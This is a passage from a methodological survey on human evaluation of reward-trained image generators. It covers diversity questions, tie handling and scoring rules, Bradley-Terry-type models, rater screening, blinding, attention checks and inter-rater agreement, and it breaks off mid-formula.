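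Raters strongly favoured AIG on diversity and quality, and it did no worse on match to the prompt. Participants could vote as often as they liked, so a few people could have dominated the total, but the results changed little when Jena and colleagues weighted each participant equally. The prompts are a bigger limitation. The researchers picked 40 complex ones by hand from over 1,600, so strictly speaking the result applies only to those 40. The votes were also spread over 160 combinations of prompt and configuration, or about nine votes each.

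Sorokin and colleagues compared ordinary ReFL with ImageReFL, a variant that uses the starting model for the early steps and trains the generator to improve images in the last few. Raters saw a row of images from each method, in random order. The win rates below are for ImageReFL. The paper gives no rule for counting "no preference" answers.

| Starting model | Proxy reward | Diversity | Match to the prompt | Appeal |
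|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| SD 1.5 | PickScore | 74.1% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| SDXL | HPSv2.1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| SDXL | PickScore | 77.3% | 60.8% | 68.8% |

The first row is the most instructive, because ImageReFL won easily on diversity but lost slightly on appeal. The prompts came from the test set of HPDv2, the dataset of human votes used to train HPSv2. HPSv2 is probably most reliable on prompts like these, so a broader set might have revealed more faults in the models trained with it as a reward.

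Like the GRPO-Guard evaluation, neither study had raters compare a trained model with the starting model, so the votes don't show how much reward training reduced variety.

Albuquerque and colleagues tested five generators, including Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1. Each of their 86 prompts named a simple subject, such as an apple, and came with one attribute to judge, such as colour. They generated 20 images per prompt from each model and combined them at random into ten sets of eight. Each image appeared in four sets on average, so the ten comparisons for a prompt overlapped heavily. The researchers sensibly merged these comparisons into one result per prompt before testing for differences. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 performed best, with no other model significantly better than either.

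A judgement took 32 seconds on average, so 24,591 of them would take nearly 220 hours. The design as described would require 43,000 judgements (86 prompts, ten pairs of models, ten comparisons and five raters), so some comparisons apparently had fewer raters or did not run. A study with one trained model and one baseline has only one pair of models to compare, so this approach would take much less time.

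### Wording the diversity question

Before the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues used ten test cases with known answers to check whether raters could answer the question. In one, the attribute was the colour of flowers. One group of images showed roses in eight colours, another showed eight kinds of flower, all red, and a third varied both. A rater judging colour should find the roses more diverse than the red flowers.

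When the question didn't name the attribute, raters matched the expected answer in 30.0% of comparisons with sets of four and 26.7% with sets of eight. Picking at random among "left", "right" and "equal" would give about 33%. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four, but only to 53.3% for sets of eight. Asking raters to count the variants in each set, such as different colours, before choosing raised accuracy for sets of eight further, to 77.9%.

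The low scores suggest that raters asked about diversity in general must each decide which differences count, which makes their combined votes hard to interpret. Eight kinds of red flower, for example, are diverse, but not in colour. The scores don't show that people can't see diversity without help. The percentages are also rough, since they rest on ten test cases and the answer key had flaws. In one set of chairs meant to show eight materials, every rater counted only three or four. The researchers looked again and found that the chairs did look alike, possibly because materials such as metal and aluminium are hard to tell apart in a picture.

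Sets of four were easier to judge, but larger sets are better at exposing partial repetition. Suppose a trained model gives the same face to a random 30% of its portraits. A set of four will include that face at least twice about 35% of the time, and a set of eight about 74% of the time. Eight images with a counting step therefore look like a better choice for detecting partial repetition than four without one.

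Counting variants also has a flaw, which is that it ignores how often each one appears. A set with seven copies of one face and a single different face has two variants, and so does a set split four and four. For reward hacking, it may be more useful to count the images that appear to show the same person or the same pose, since this measures repetition directly.

The experimenter still has to choose which attributes to name. Faces, poses, backgrounds and artistic style are obvious candidates, because reward-trained models have lost variety in all of them. Raters should also be able to recognise the attributes. Albuquerque and colleagues found architectural style difficult, and suspect that judging it depends on the rater's cultural background. An open question such as "Do these images repeat anything they shouldn't?" can reveal sameness that nobody predicted, though its answers are better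 treated as suggestions to investigate than counted as votes.

Users can also supply attributes. When Khanuja and colleagues showed people images of a group at a table with laptops and books, one wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted a mix of ethnicities. For their main test, 58 participants wrote 405 such requests while using the system. These requests show the variety people want better than an experimenter's list would, but collecting them takes an extra round of recruitment.

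Diversity also has to be weighed against relevance, since a model that ignores the prompt can easily produce varied pictures. Ram and colleagues ran separate studies of overall preference, using single images, and of diversity, using sets of four. But they told the diversity raters to also consider how well the images matched the prompt and the subject, so their votes may partly reflect accuracy rather than diversity.

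Khanuja and colleagues measured variation and prompt match separately. Raters saw two sets of four images and scored each set from 1 to 10, once for variation in the requested attribute and once for match to the prompt. The researchers calculated one win rate for variation alone and a stricter one that counted a win only if the more varied set also matched the prompt at least as well. On variation alone, their system won 64% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the generator and the rival method. It won by that much partly because only their system had received the request that raters were judging. A trained model and its starting model would both get the same prompt, so the stricter win rate would be a fairer test for comparing them.

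## Forced choice or a tie option

Offering a tie option affects both the win rate and what it means. In the trial by Collins and colleagues, about half of the answers were "unsure", even though two scorers had ranked the images in every pair in opposite order. If the form had offered only "left" and "right", those raters would have had to pick an image, and the totals would not have shown how little difference they saw.

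### What each format measures

We can model a rater as forming a noisy impression of how much better one image is than another. Forced choice records only which image seemed better. With a tie option, raters name a winner only when the difference seems large enough, and each rater decides how large that is.

Forced choice can detect differences too small for any rater to be sure of. If raters choose the trained model's image 52% of the time, nearly every vote is close to a guess, but 10,000 independent votes would show the lead clearly.

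A forced-choice win rate can't distinguish a slight improvement in every image from a visible improvement in a few. Suppose training visibly improves one image in ten and doesn't change the quality of the rest. Out of 100 pairs, the trained model wins those 10 and about half of the other 90, for a win rate of about 55%. It could also get 55% if every image were very slightly better. A tie option would separate the two cases, because the first would produce about 10 wins and 90 ties. This only works if raters choose a tie when they see no difference, and often they don't.

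### Tests with photographs and dots

*Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) tested forced choice against three alternatives. In two, observers rated images from "bad" to "excellent", either alone or alongside the undistorted original. In the third, they marked on a sliding scale how much better one image was than another. The images were ten photographs, each at three levels of compression and three levels of sharpening.

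Forced choice separated similar images best. The researchers measured this by effect size, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Forced choice had a significantly larger effect size than either rating method. The sliding scale fell in between and did not differ significantly from any of the others. Forced choice was also quick. In half an hour, most observers could compare two versions of an image 170 times by forced choice, 130 times with the sliding scale and 65 times by rating single images.

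This is good evidence for comparing images instead of rating them one at a time. It is weaker evidence against a tie option, because Mantiuk and colleagues did not test forced choice against the same question with a tie allowed. Even with forced choice, they estimated that an experimenter would need about 2,700 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two neighbouring compression levels of one photograph.

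Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, did make the direct comparison. They showed crowd workers two images of scattered dots for five seconds and asked which had more. One image had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each of the 254 workers answered 40 questions under forced choice and 40 with a "not sure" option, in random order. The researchers excluded 19 workers who failed or skipped too many questions. Adding up the published counts over all levels of difficulty gives these totals:

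| Format | Correct | Not sure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 6,695 | – | 2,637 |
| With "not sure" | 6,092 | 931 | 2,309 |

Workers used the "not sure" option sparingly. Even when they compared 300 dots with 302, where forced-choice answers were only 55% correct, 64 of 464 answers were "not sure" and 190 were wrong. A tie option therefore removes only some of the guesses.

The "not sure" answers also contained information. Offering the option reduced correct answers by 603 and wrong answers by 328, so workers who said "not sure" would probably have been right about 65% of the time if they had been forced to choose. Jenadeleh and colleagues split these answers evenly between correct and wrong, a practice dating back to the 19th-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. An even split counts too few of them as correct, which may be why workers seemed less sensitive when they had the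 option. They needed an estimated 27.1 extra dots to answer correctly 75% of the time, compared with 25.2 under forced choice.

With the option, the share of correct answers followed the true number of dots more closely (a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.83 without it). Workers also found the task slightly less mentally demanding, with a median score of 75.0 out of 100 instead of 77.5, though their overall workload scores did not differ significantly. These gains are modest, and counting dots has a right answer, unlike choosing a picture. I don't think either experiment settles which format is more sensitive for generated images, so the choice of format should depend on the claim being tested.

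### Pairs with nothing to prefer

Food researchers have measured how often people report a preference between two identical samples of a product. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes such trials with over 2,000 consumers. When the answer sheet for identical potato chips had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it, wherever it stood on the sheet, and the other 70% or so named a favourite. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) also reports that most consumers expressed false preferences in tests with chips, orange juice and cookies. False preferences were slightly less common when people were asked how much they liked each sample.

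The way a form offers the tie option affects how often raters choose it. Jeon and colleagues raised the share of "no preference" answers to as much as 60% by offering two or three versions of that answer instead of one. Korean consumers generally chose it less often than Americans did. If one image study has a 30% tie rate and another has 50%, the difference may therefore come from the forms or the raters rather than the images.

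*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) discusses one response, which is to remove people who report a preference between identical samples. At the rates that Jeon and colleagues found, this would remove about 70% of the raters. It also seems harsh, because *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) describes a general tendency to name a preference, not a habit of a few careless people.

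A better use of identical pairs is as a reference for the real votes. Sensory researchers call the share of people who report a preference between identical samples the identicality norm. For images, there are two ways to estimate something similar:

- **The same image twice.** Any preference is false. But raters can often see that the two images match, which is harder to tell with potato chips, so this probably understates how often they guess on real pairs.
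- **Two images from the same model, with different seeds.** Raters may have a real preference between these images, but neither side has a better model. The votes show how many ties to expect when the models are equally good and equally varied in style.

The second kind is more useful for testing a reward gain. But if the main comparison uses shared seeds, its pairs may look more alike than the same-model pairs, and that alone may make ties more common.

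Same-model pairs can reveal split preferences that the win rate hides. Suppose raters judge 100 same-model pairs and record 35 votes for each side and 30 ties. They also compare the trained model with the baseline 100 times and record 45 wins, 45 losses and 10 ties. The win rate is even, but the drop in ties suggests that training changed the images noticeably. Raters may disagree about a new style, or the trained model may do better on some prompts and worse on others.

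The reference votes have sampling error too. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) found that an earlier test gave too many false alarms unless the norm came from a very large sample. The chi-squared statistic measures how far two sets of counts differ. In the example above, it is 19.0 if the analyst treats the same-model shares as exact, and 12.5 if the analyst allows for their sampling error. Both values would be significant for independent votes, but the first overstates the evidence.

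### Three ways to score a tie

Suppose a study makes 100 comparisons between a trained model and its baseline. The trained model wins 45, loses 25 and ties 30. These counts give three different win rates:

| Rule | Calculation | Win rate | Win rate if wins equalled losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties as non-wins | 45 / 100 | 45% | 35% |
| Ties as half | (45 + 15) / 100 | 60% | 50% |
| Ties dropped | 45 / 70 | 64.3% | 50% |

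Counting ties as non-wins is the scoring rule that is easiest to misread. If 30% of comparisons are ties, a 45% win rate looks like a defeat, although the trained model lost only 25% and so won nearly twice as often as it lost. Readers need the tie rate to know that an even match would have given a 35% win rate.

Published figures have the same problem. In *Generation Navigator*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an automatic scorer to compare two ways of continuing from a first image, generating a new one or editing it. Generating a new image won in 47.0% of cases, editing won in 39.4%, and 13.6% were ties. The win rate for generating a new image is below half, at 47.0%, if ties count as non-wins, but it is 53.8% if each tie counts as half a win and 54.4% if ties are dropped.

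A win rate that excludes ties measures how often a model wins when raters name a winner, but doesn't show how often they name one. A result of 9 wins, 5 losses and 86 ties would also give 64.3%, although raters saw no difference in most of those pairs.

Counting each tie as half a win keeps every comparison in the total. The win rate is then 50% plus half the trained model's lead (wins minus losses), so a lead of 20 percentage points gives 60%. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in an automatic leaderboard of image generators. The rule is a sensible default, but it loses information, since 20 wins and 80 ties give the same 60% as 60 wins and 40 losses.

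### The Bradley-Terry model

A win rate describes one pair of models. To put several models on one scale, or to predict a match that nobody has run, an analyst needs a model of how votes arise. The Bradley-Terry model gives each image generator a positive number called its strength. Write λ_T for the trained model's strength and λ_B for the baseline's, and let p be the chance that the trained model wins a decisive vote. The model assumes that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the strengths:

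p / (1 − p) = λ_T / λ_B

Solving for p gives:

p = λ_T / (λ_T + λ_B) = r / (r + 1), where r = λ_T / λ_B

The probability p depends only on the ratio r, so doubling both strengths leaves p unchanged. Taking logarithms gives the form that reward scorers use. If d = ln r is the gap between the two log strengths, then p = σ(d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as before.

The same formula follows if we model a rater's noisy impression as d + e, where e is random error that falls below any value z with probability σ(z). The rater picks the trained model when d + e is above zero, which happens with probability σ(d).

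Fitting the model to the 70 decisive votes means finding the p that makes 45 wins and 25 losses most likely. Maximising p^45 × (1 − p)^25 gives p = 45/70 and r = 45/25 = 1.80. The model has no tie outcome, so this fit leaves out the 30 ties. Counting half of them as wins and half as losses would give r = 60/40 = 1.50.

### Two ways to include ties

Two extensions assign ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind both, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) covers them for chatbot rankings, where ties are common.

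Rao and Kupper published theirs in 1967. They reasoned that people can't perceive very small differences, so they added a threshold τ, which is zero or more. The rater picks the trained model if d + e is above τ, picks the baseline if it is below −τ, and otherwise calls a tie. With θ = e^τ, the probabilities are:

- P(trained model wins) = r / (r + θ)
- P(baseline wins) = 1 / (1 + θr)
- P(tie) = (θ² − 1)r / ((r + θ)(1 + θr))

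When θ = 1, the threshold is zero, ties have zero probability, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the example, the trained model wins 45% of comparisons, so r/θ = 45/55. The baseline wins 25%, so rθ = 75/25 = 3. Multiplying the two equations gives r² = 2.45, so r is about 1.57. Dividing the second by the first gives θ² = 3.67, so θ is about 1.91.

Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. The chances of winning should stay in the ratio r whether or not raters can call a tie. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, meaning the square root of their product. With a number δ, zero or more, that sets how common ties are, the probabilities are:

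- P(trained model wins) = r / (r + 1 + δ√r)
- P(baseline wins) = 1 / (r + 1 + δ√r)
- P(tie) = δ√r / (r + 1 + δ√r)

At δ = 0 this also becomes the Bradley-Terry model. The ratio of wins to losses gives r = 45/25 = 1.80, and the ties give δ = 30/√(45 × 25), or about 0.89.

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that a Davidson fit uses each side's wins plus half its ties. The fit must also match the total number of ties, and the two conditions together reproduce the original 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties. The fitted ratio is therefore 45 to 25, or 1.80, rather than the 60 to 40, or 1.50, given by counting ties as half-wins. The half-win score gives the right order when every model meets every other equally often, but it doesn't give the fitted size of the gap.

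### Why the two ratios differ

Both extensions reproduce the example's counts exactly, so these votes can't show which is right. They differ in what they imply about the 30 ties. Setting θ to 1 or δ to 0 shows how each model predicts that the same raters would vote under forced choice:

| Model | Strength ratio | Forced-choice win rate | Implied split of the 30 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1.80 | 64.3% | 19.3 to 10.7 |
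| Rao-Kupper | 1.57 | 61.0% | 16.0 to 14.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties as half | 1.50 | 60.0% | 15.0 to 15.0 |

Under the Davidson model, the decision to name a winner is separate from the choice of winner. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) calls this a gated model. If raters had to choose, the tied comparisons would therefore split in the same proportion as the decisive ones. Under the Rao-Kupper model, ties occur when the rater sees almost no difference between the two images, so forced choices would split them almost evenly. In that case, the decisive votes alone exaggerate the trained model's lead, because they come from comparisons where the rater saw a larger difference.

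In the dot experiment, the same people used both formats, which allows a rough check of the two models. Based on the pooled answers from the format with a "not sure" option, Rao-Kupper predicts that 70.5% of forced-choice answers would be correct, and Davidson predicts 72.5%. The actual figure was 71.7%, which is too close to both predictions to choose between them. Pooling easy and hard questions also blurs the comparison.

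The difference matters most when two studies have different tie rates. If Rao-Kupper is right, the same two models can produce quite different results as raters become more reluctant to name a winner. With r fixed at 1.57:

| Threshold θ | Ties | Win rate, ties as non-wins | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forced choice) | 0% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 1.91 | 30% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
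| 4 | 58% | 28.1% | 57.2% | 67.2% |

A study with hesitant raters would report a bigger lead if it dropped ties and a smaller one if it counted each tie as half a win, even though the image models were the same. If Davidson's model is right, the win rate with ties dropped stays at 64.3%, and the rate with ties counted as half changes more. No scoring rule is stable under both models of ties, so comparing win rates from studies with very different tie rates is risky.

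### Graded answers and "both bad"

Some studies have raters mark how much better the winner is, for example "slightly" or "much". Mantiuk and colleagues tested a sliding-scale version of this and found no benefit over plain forced choice, even though each answer contained more information and took longer. Raters also use such scales differently, so the researchers had to rescale each person's answers before combining them.

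Grades can still help detect reward hacking, because a trained model may win often by a little but occasionally lose badly. Suppose 10 of the 45 wins in the example are "much better" and 35 are "slightly better", while 20 of the 25 losses are "much worse". If "much" counts as two points and "slightly" as one, the trained model leads 55 to 45. If "much" counts as four, it trails 75 to 85. The votes don't show which weight is correct, so it is safer to report the number of answers in each grade than to rely on a single score. If the share of "much worse" votes is high, those images are worth looking at whatever the total.

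A preference also doesn't show whether either image is any good. ASTM, an organisation that publishes standard test methods, notes that people may prefer one product to another and still find the preferred one unacceptable. A "both bad" answer helps separate ties between two good images from ties between two bad ones. Both kinds count as ties in the win rate, but the report should list them separately. The potato-chip trials suggest that an extra tie option may also raise the total number of ties.

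"Both bad" is a poor measure of how often a model fails, because it only records cases where both models fail. If each model produces an unusable image for 30% of prompts, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only 9%. To measure the failure rate, an experimenter can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each image, such as "Would you accept this image for this prompt?"

### Picking one winner from several models

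A study can show raters one image from each of several models and ask them to pick the best. This seems efficient because one vote compares all the models. The Bradley-Terry model extends to this case using a rule proposed by R. Duncan Luce. Under this rule, the chance that a rater picks a given model's image is that model's strength divided by the total strength of all the models shown.

A share of the votes in a group is not comparable with a pairwise win rate. Four equally preferred models would each get 25% of the votes. If one model gets 30% and the other three share the rest equally, Luce's rule implies that the leading model would win about 56% of decisive votes against any one of the others.

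Luce's rule fails when some models are very similar. Suppose the trained model has a strength of 1.8 and the baseline 1, so the trained model wins 64.3% of decisive votes between them. The experimenter then adds the next checkpoint from the same run, whose images look almost the same as the trained model's and are just as good.

| | Trained model | Next checkpoint | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 39.1% | 39.1% | 21.7% |
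| If the two checkpoints look alike | 32.1% | 32.1% | 35.7% |

In the second row, the 64.3% who like the trained look split their votes between two nearly identical checkpoints, so the baseline comes first even though it would lose to either checkpoint in a head-to-head comparison. Studies of reward training are especially prone to this vote splitting because checkpoints from one run, and models trained on the same reward, often share a style. Conversely, adding several versions of the baseline would make a trained model look better than it is.

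If a study records only each rater's favourite, the problem is hard to fix afterwards. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) makes the related point that standard models for pairs are not enough on their own for three-way comparisons in which each judge reports only a favourite. Asking raters to rank all the images preserves more information. A rater who ranks the trained model first, the next checkpoint second and the baseline third has shown that both checkpoints beat the baseline. Showing the images in pairs is simpler and gives the same head-to-head results without asking raters to compare several at once.

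If a group form allows ties, raters may name two or more joint winners. The extension by Firth and colleagues gives joint winners half a win each if there are two, and a third each if there are three. It keeps Luce's rule for outright wins, so it doesn't prevent vote splitting.

### Which format to use, and what to report

For the four claims that developers tend to make about reward training, these formats are reasonable starting points:

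| Claim | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training improved the images | Pairs with a tie option | Shows how often people see an improvement, as well as its direction |
| Method A hacks less than method B | Forced choice between pairs | The difference may be small, and a tie threshold could hide it |
| The gain did no harm elsewhere | Pairs with a tie option, plus same-model pairs | Helps to distinguish similar images from divided opinion |
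| Training went too far | Forced choice, each checkpoint against the same baseline | Avoids changes in the tie threshold and vote splitting between checkpoints |

If rare but serious faults are the main concern, the experimenter can add grades or ask whether each image is acceptable. To get both a forced-choice win rate and a measure of indifference, the experimenter can ask raters to pick a winner and then ask whether they guessed. Some raters will probably be reluctant to admit guessing, so the experimenter also needs same-model pairs as a reference for the second answer.

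Whatever the format, the effect of ties on the sample size needs attention before voting starts, and every report should give these counts for each criterion:

- wins, losses and ties for each pair of models, with "both good" and "both bad" separate if the form offered them
- the number of comparisons that raters saw, including any they skipped or that the analyst excluded
- the same three counts for any identical or same-model pairs
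- the number of answers in each grade, if the form used grades
- for image groups, the models in each group and the number of votes for each, including joint wins

Studies should report the exact wording of the answers with the counts, and the rule for handling ties with the win rate. The example would be reported as 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties, for a win rate of 60% with each tie counted as half a win.

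## Recruiting raters and running the session

Whatever the response format, raters' answers are of little use if the raters click without looking, know which model made which image, or view the images at too small a size to notice a sixth finger. Most of these problems can be detected in the votes, so the experimenter can check for them as well as try to prevent them.

Published studies have often left out details that readers would need to repeat them. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers from 2017 to 2022, of which only 20 included a human evaluation. Of those, 11 reported the number of raters, five the instructions and four the number of ratings per sample. None reported how well the raters agreed, and many used fewer than 100 samples per model. When Otani and colleagues ranked four models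 themselves, they needed more than 100 prompts to get a consistent order.

Practice seems to have improved only partly. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent papers in which people judged long machine-written texts. Only about half included guidelines for the raters, and very few reported statistical confidence or calculated the sample size they needed. The survey covers text, so its figures may not hold for images. Several recent image and video studies report agreement between raters, but they are too few to show how common this has become.

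### Who rates

Crowd workers are quick to recruit and more like ordinary users than laboratory staff are, but some of them rush. Otani and colleagues tested ways of screening workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers rated 100 photographs and 100 generated images from 1 to 5 for how real they looked. They measured agreement between workers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

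| Workers admitted | Agreement | Median time | Score, generated images | Score, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.11 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experienced, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, and passed a short skills test | 0.37 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Holding the platform's "Master" status | 0.53 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The least screened group rated photographs only 0.97 points above generated images, while the Masters rated them 1.93 points above. Careless raters shrink measured differences, including win rates. If 30% of votes are random and the trained model would win 65% of the careful ones, the measured win rate will be 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 50% = 60.5%. This can hide harm as well as improvement, so a claim that training did no harm needs the strictest screening.

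Otani and colleagues paid workers five cents per task, or about $10 an hour at the median completion time of 18 seconds. They also capped the number of tasks per worker so that a few people could not dominate the results. They still received many submissions that appeared to come from automation tools.

Trained assessors cost more but can apply detailed instructions consistently. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) used them to test generators fine-tuned on 3,350 selected images. Han and colleagues used a much lighter approach to judge their text-accuracy models.

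| | Startsev and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | The first 30 in the test set |
| Raters | Professional assessors who had passed training and a test | One of the paper's authors |
| Votes per pair on each criterion | 3 | 1 |
| Criteria | Match to the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity, defects | Text accuracy, visual quality |
| Verdict | Majority of the three votes | The single vote |

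Han and colleagues describe their set-up openly, and it would do for a pilot, but it provides weak evidence. The rater had a stake in the result, and the published protocol doesn't mention hiding the model names or randomizing which side each model's image appeared on. With only one vote per pair, agreement between raters can't be measured, so a reader can't tell a clear win from one person's taste. With 30 prompts, changing one vote from a loss to a win raises the win rate by 3.3 percentage points.

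The majority rule in *Alchemist* produces win rates that are not comparable with shares of individual votes. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the trained model's image in every pair. The majority will then choose it 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. If the raters instead always agree, and the trained model wins 60% of the pairs, the majority result is also 60%. With a tie option, three raters can give three different answers and leave no majority. Publishing the individual votes lets readers calculate both the majority win rate and the share of votes.

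Domain experts are worth recruiting when raters need specialist knowledge to see a fault. In *GENFIG1* (2026), nine published researchers ranked candidate figures for scientific papers, a task that an ordinary crowd worker could hardly do. Recruiting from one's own laboratory is cheaper. The 12 raters in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, were unpaid students from the research group that ran it. Such raters may share the group's expectations, and they have probably seen more generated images than most users. If the claim is about users, screened crowd workers are usually the better choice.

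### Instructions and practice trials

Vague instructions lead raters to interpret the same criterion differently, which lowers their agreement. When Otani and colleagues replaced typical labels on a five-point scale with more specific ones, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for match to the prompt and from 0.18 to 0.39 for image quality. But the new quality question was whether the image looked real or AI-generated, so part of the gain came from narrowing the question. Like the realism wording that Han and colleagues used, this wording could also reward a model for drifting toward photograph-like images.

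Breaking a judgement into steps is another way to get raters to answer the same question. In *Alchemist*, raters assessing prompt match answered questions about the main objects, then secondary objects, then objects the prompt hadn't requested, before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues, who ran a small human check of their automatic leaderboard, gave raters a checklist for prompt match and told them to ignore style. Both methods suit narrow criteria. For the overall question, a checklist or a warning to look out for extra limbs would steer raters toward faults the experimenter already knew about.

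Practice trials keep the learning period out of the results. Without them, raters' first votes tend to be slower than later ones, with more ties and less agreement. The practice pairs should use prompts from outside the study, and the experimenter should discard the practice votes.

Some studies also require a qualification test. *KnowVis* (2026), which studied whether generators draw on factual knowledge, admitted only raters who passed a test scored against reference answers. Such a test works for judging spelling or object counts, but an overall preference has no reference answer, so the test would select people who share the experimenter's taste.

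### Hiding the models and shuffling the pairs

Raters who know which model is new may favour it, or may look harder for its faults. File names, watermarks, image sizes and loading speeds can all reveal which model made an image, even if its name isn't shown. This bias cannot be reliably detected from the votes, because it looks the same as a real preference. The experimenter can ask raters afterwards what they thought the study was testing and whether they could tell the models apart. Authors are hard to blind because they may recognise their own model's style.

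Randomizing which side each model's image appears on protects against raters' habit of clicking one side. Suppose the trained model and the baseline are equally good, but raters cast 10% of votes for the left image without looking. The trained model wins 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55% of votes if its image is always on the left, but 50% if it appears equally often on each side.

Bias toward one side shows up in the left-side win rate, the share of decisive votes that went to the left image. If each model appears equally often on each side, this rate should be close to 50%, however good the trained model is. In 1,200 independent decisive votes, chance alone will rarely move it by more than three points, so 55% would indicate a real bias. Checking each rater separately is also useful, because someone who chose the left image 90% of the time was probably not comparing the pictures. Balancing the sides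 stops such votes from favouring either model, but they still pull the trained model's win rate toward 50%.

Trial order matters because people get tired. At 15 seconds a pair, 400 pairs take 100 minutes. If everyone sees the same order, the last prompts always get the least attention, and raters may miss misspellings if the lettering prompts come at the end. Signs of fatigue are faster answers, more ties or lower agreement late in the session. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) randomized the trial order and the side each image appeared on independently for each rater, and hid the models' identities.

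### Display size and time

Small pictures hide distorted fingers and garbled letters, which helps the model that makes more of these errors. Otani and colleagues found that one study showed every image at 256 × 256 pixels, while others mixed resolutions. Both images in a pair should appear at the same size, large enough to show fine faults, and raters should be able to zoom. In *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026), raters comparing two cleaned-up microscope images could magnify them up to ten times. Recording the window size lets the experimenter test whether small displays are hiding faults. If the trained model does well on phones and poorly on large screens, its faults are probably in the details.

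A short time limit has a similar effect, because raters must go by first impressions. That could favour the vivid colours that some reward-trained models produce. *Image generation evaluation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists both rapid and unlimited viewing among current practices. For most tests of reward hacking, unlimited viewing with recorded times seems safer. Researchers can then learn from any difference in win rate between fast and slow votes.

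Raters should not be able to answer until both images have loaded. *Alchemist* also included an "error loading images" answer, which keeps a broken image from counting as a loss for the model that made it.

### Check trials and exclusions

Check trials catch raters who aren't paying attention. An obvious check pairs a good image with one made for a completely different prompt. Pairs of identical images measure how often raters report a preference when there is no difference, and shouldn't be used to fail anyone.

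One obvious attention check is not enough, because a rater who clicks at random passes it half the time. With eight checks and one miss allowed, that rater passes only 3.5% of the time, while an attentive rater who misses 3% of checks still passes about 98% of the time.

Repeated trials measure whether raters agree with themselves. The experimenter shows some pairs again later in the session with the sides swapped, so a rater who always clicks left contradicts themselves on every repeated pair. *CGVQM+D* (2025), a study of computer-graphics video, had raters score every video three times. It found two participants whose ratings did not follow everyone else's.

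The plan should fix the exclusion rules before voting starts, because such outliers are tempting to remove. Suppose six raters always prefer the trained model's style and four always prefer the baseline's. The win rate is 60%, but dropping the four who disagree with the majority raises it to 100%. Otani and colleagues suggest filtering workers by how well they agree with others, which is reasonable for factual questions but risky for preferences. It is better to exclude people for failed checks, impossibly fast answers or missing votes, and to report the win rate with and without them.

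Trimming can still be useful as a secondary analysis. *SynthForensics* (2026), a study of synthetic videos of people, kept 118 sessions for its main results. It then checked how those results changed when it dropped the quarter of sessions furthest from the consensus.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters gave the same answer. It can be misleading because raters sometimes match by chance. If two raters each choose the trained model 90% of the time without looking, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs.

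Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from multiplying the two raters' shares for each answer and adding the products. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends on how one-sided the votes are. In the microscopy study, raters 1 and 2 agreed on 76.2% of their shared pairs, with a kappa of 0.43. Raters 1 and 3 agreed slightly more often, on 77.6%, but their kappa was 0.33. Both favored the same method, choosing it in 74% and 86% of their shared pairs, so chance alone would have given 67% agreement, compared with 59% for raters 1 and 2. A trained model that wins nearly every vote can therefore produce a low kappa even when raters rarely disagree, so both percent agreement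 and kappa belong in the report.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It averages agreement over every pair of votes on an item and calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers. Each item needs the same number of votes, but the votes can come from different people, which suits crowd studies. *LabInstruct* (2026), a study of generated laboratory videos, reports 80.7% mean agreement among four raters and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57.

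Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

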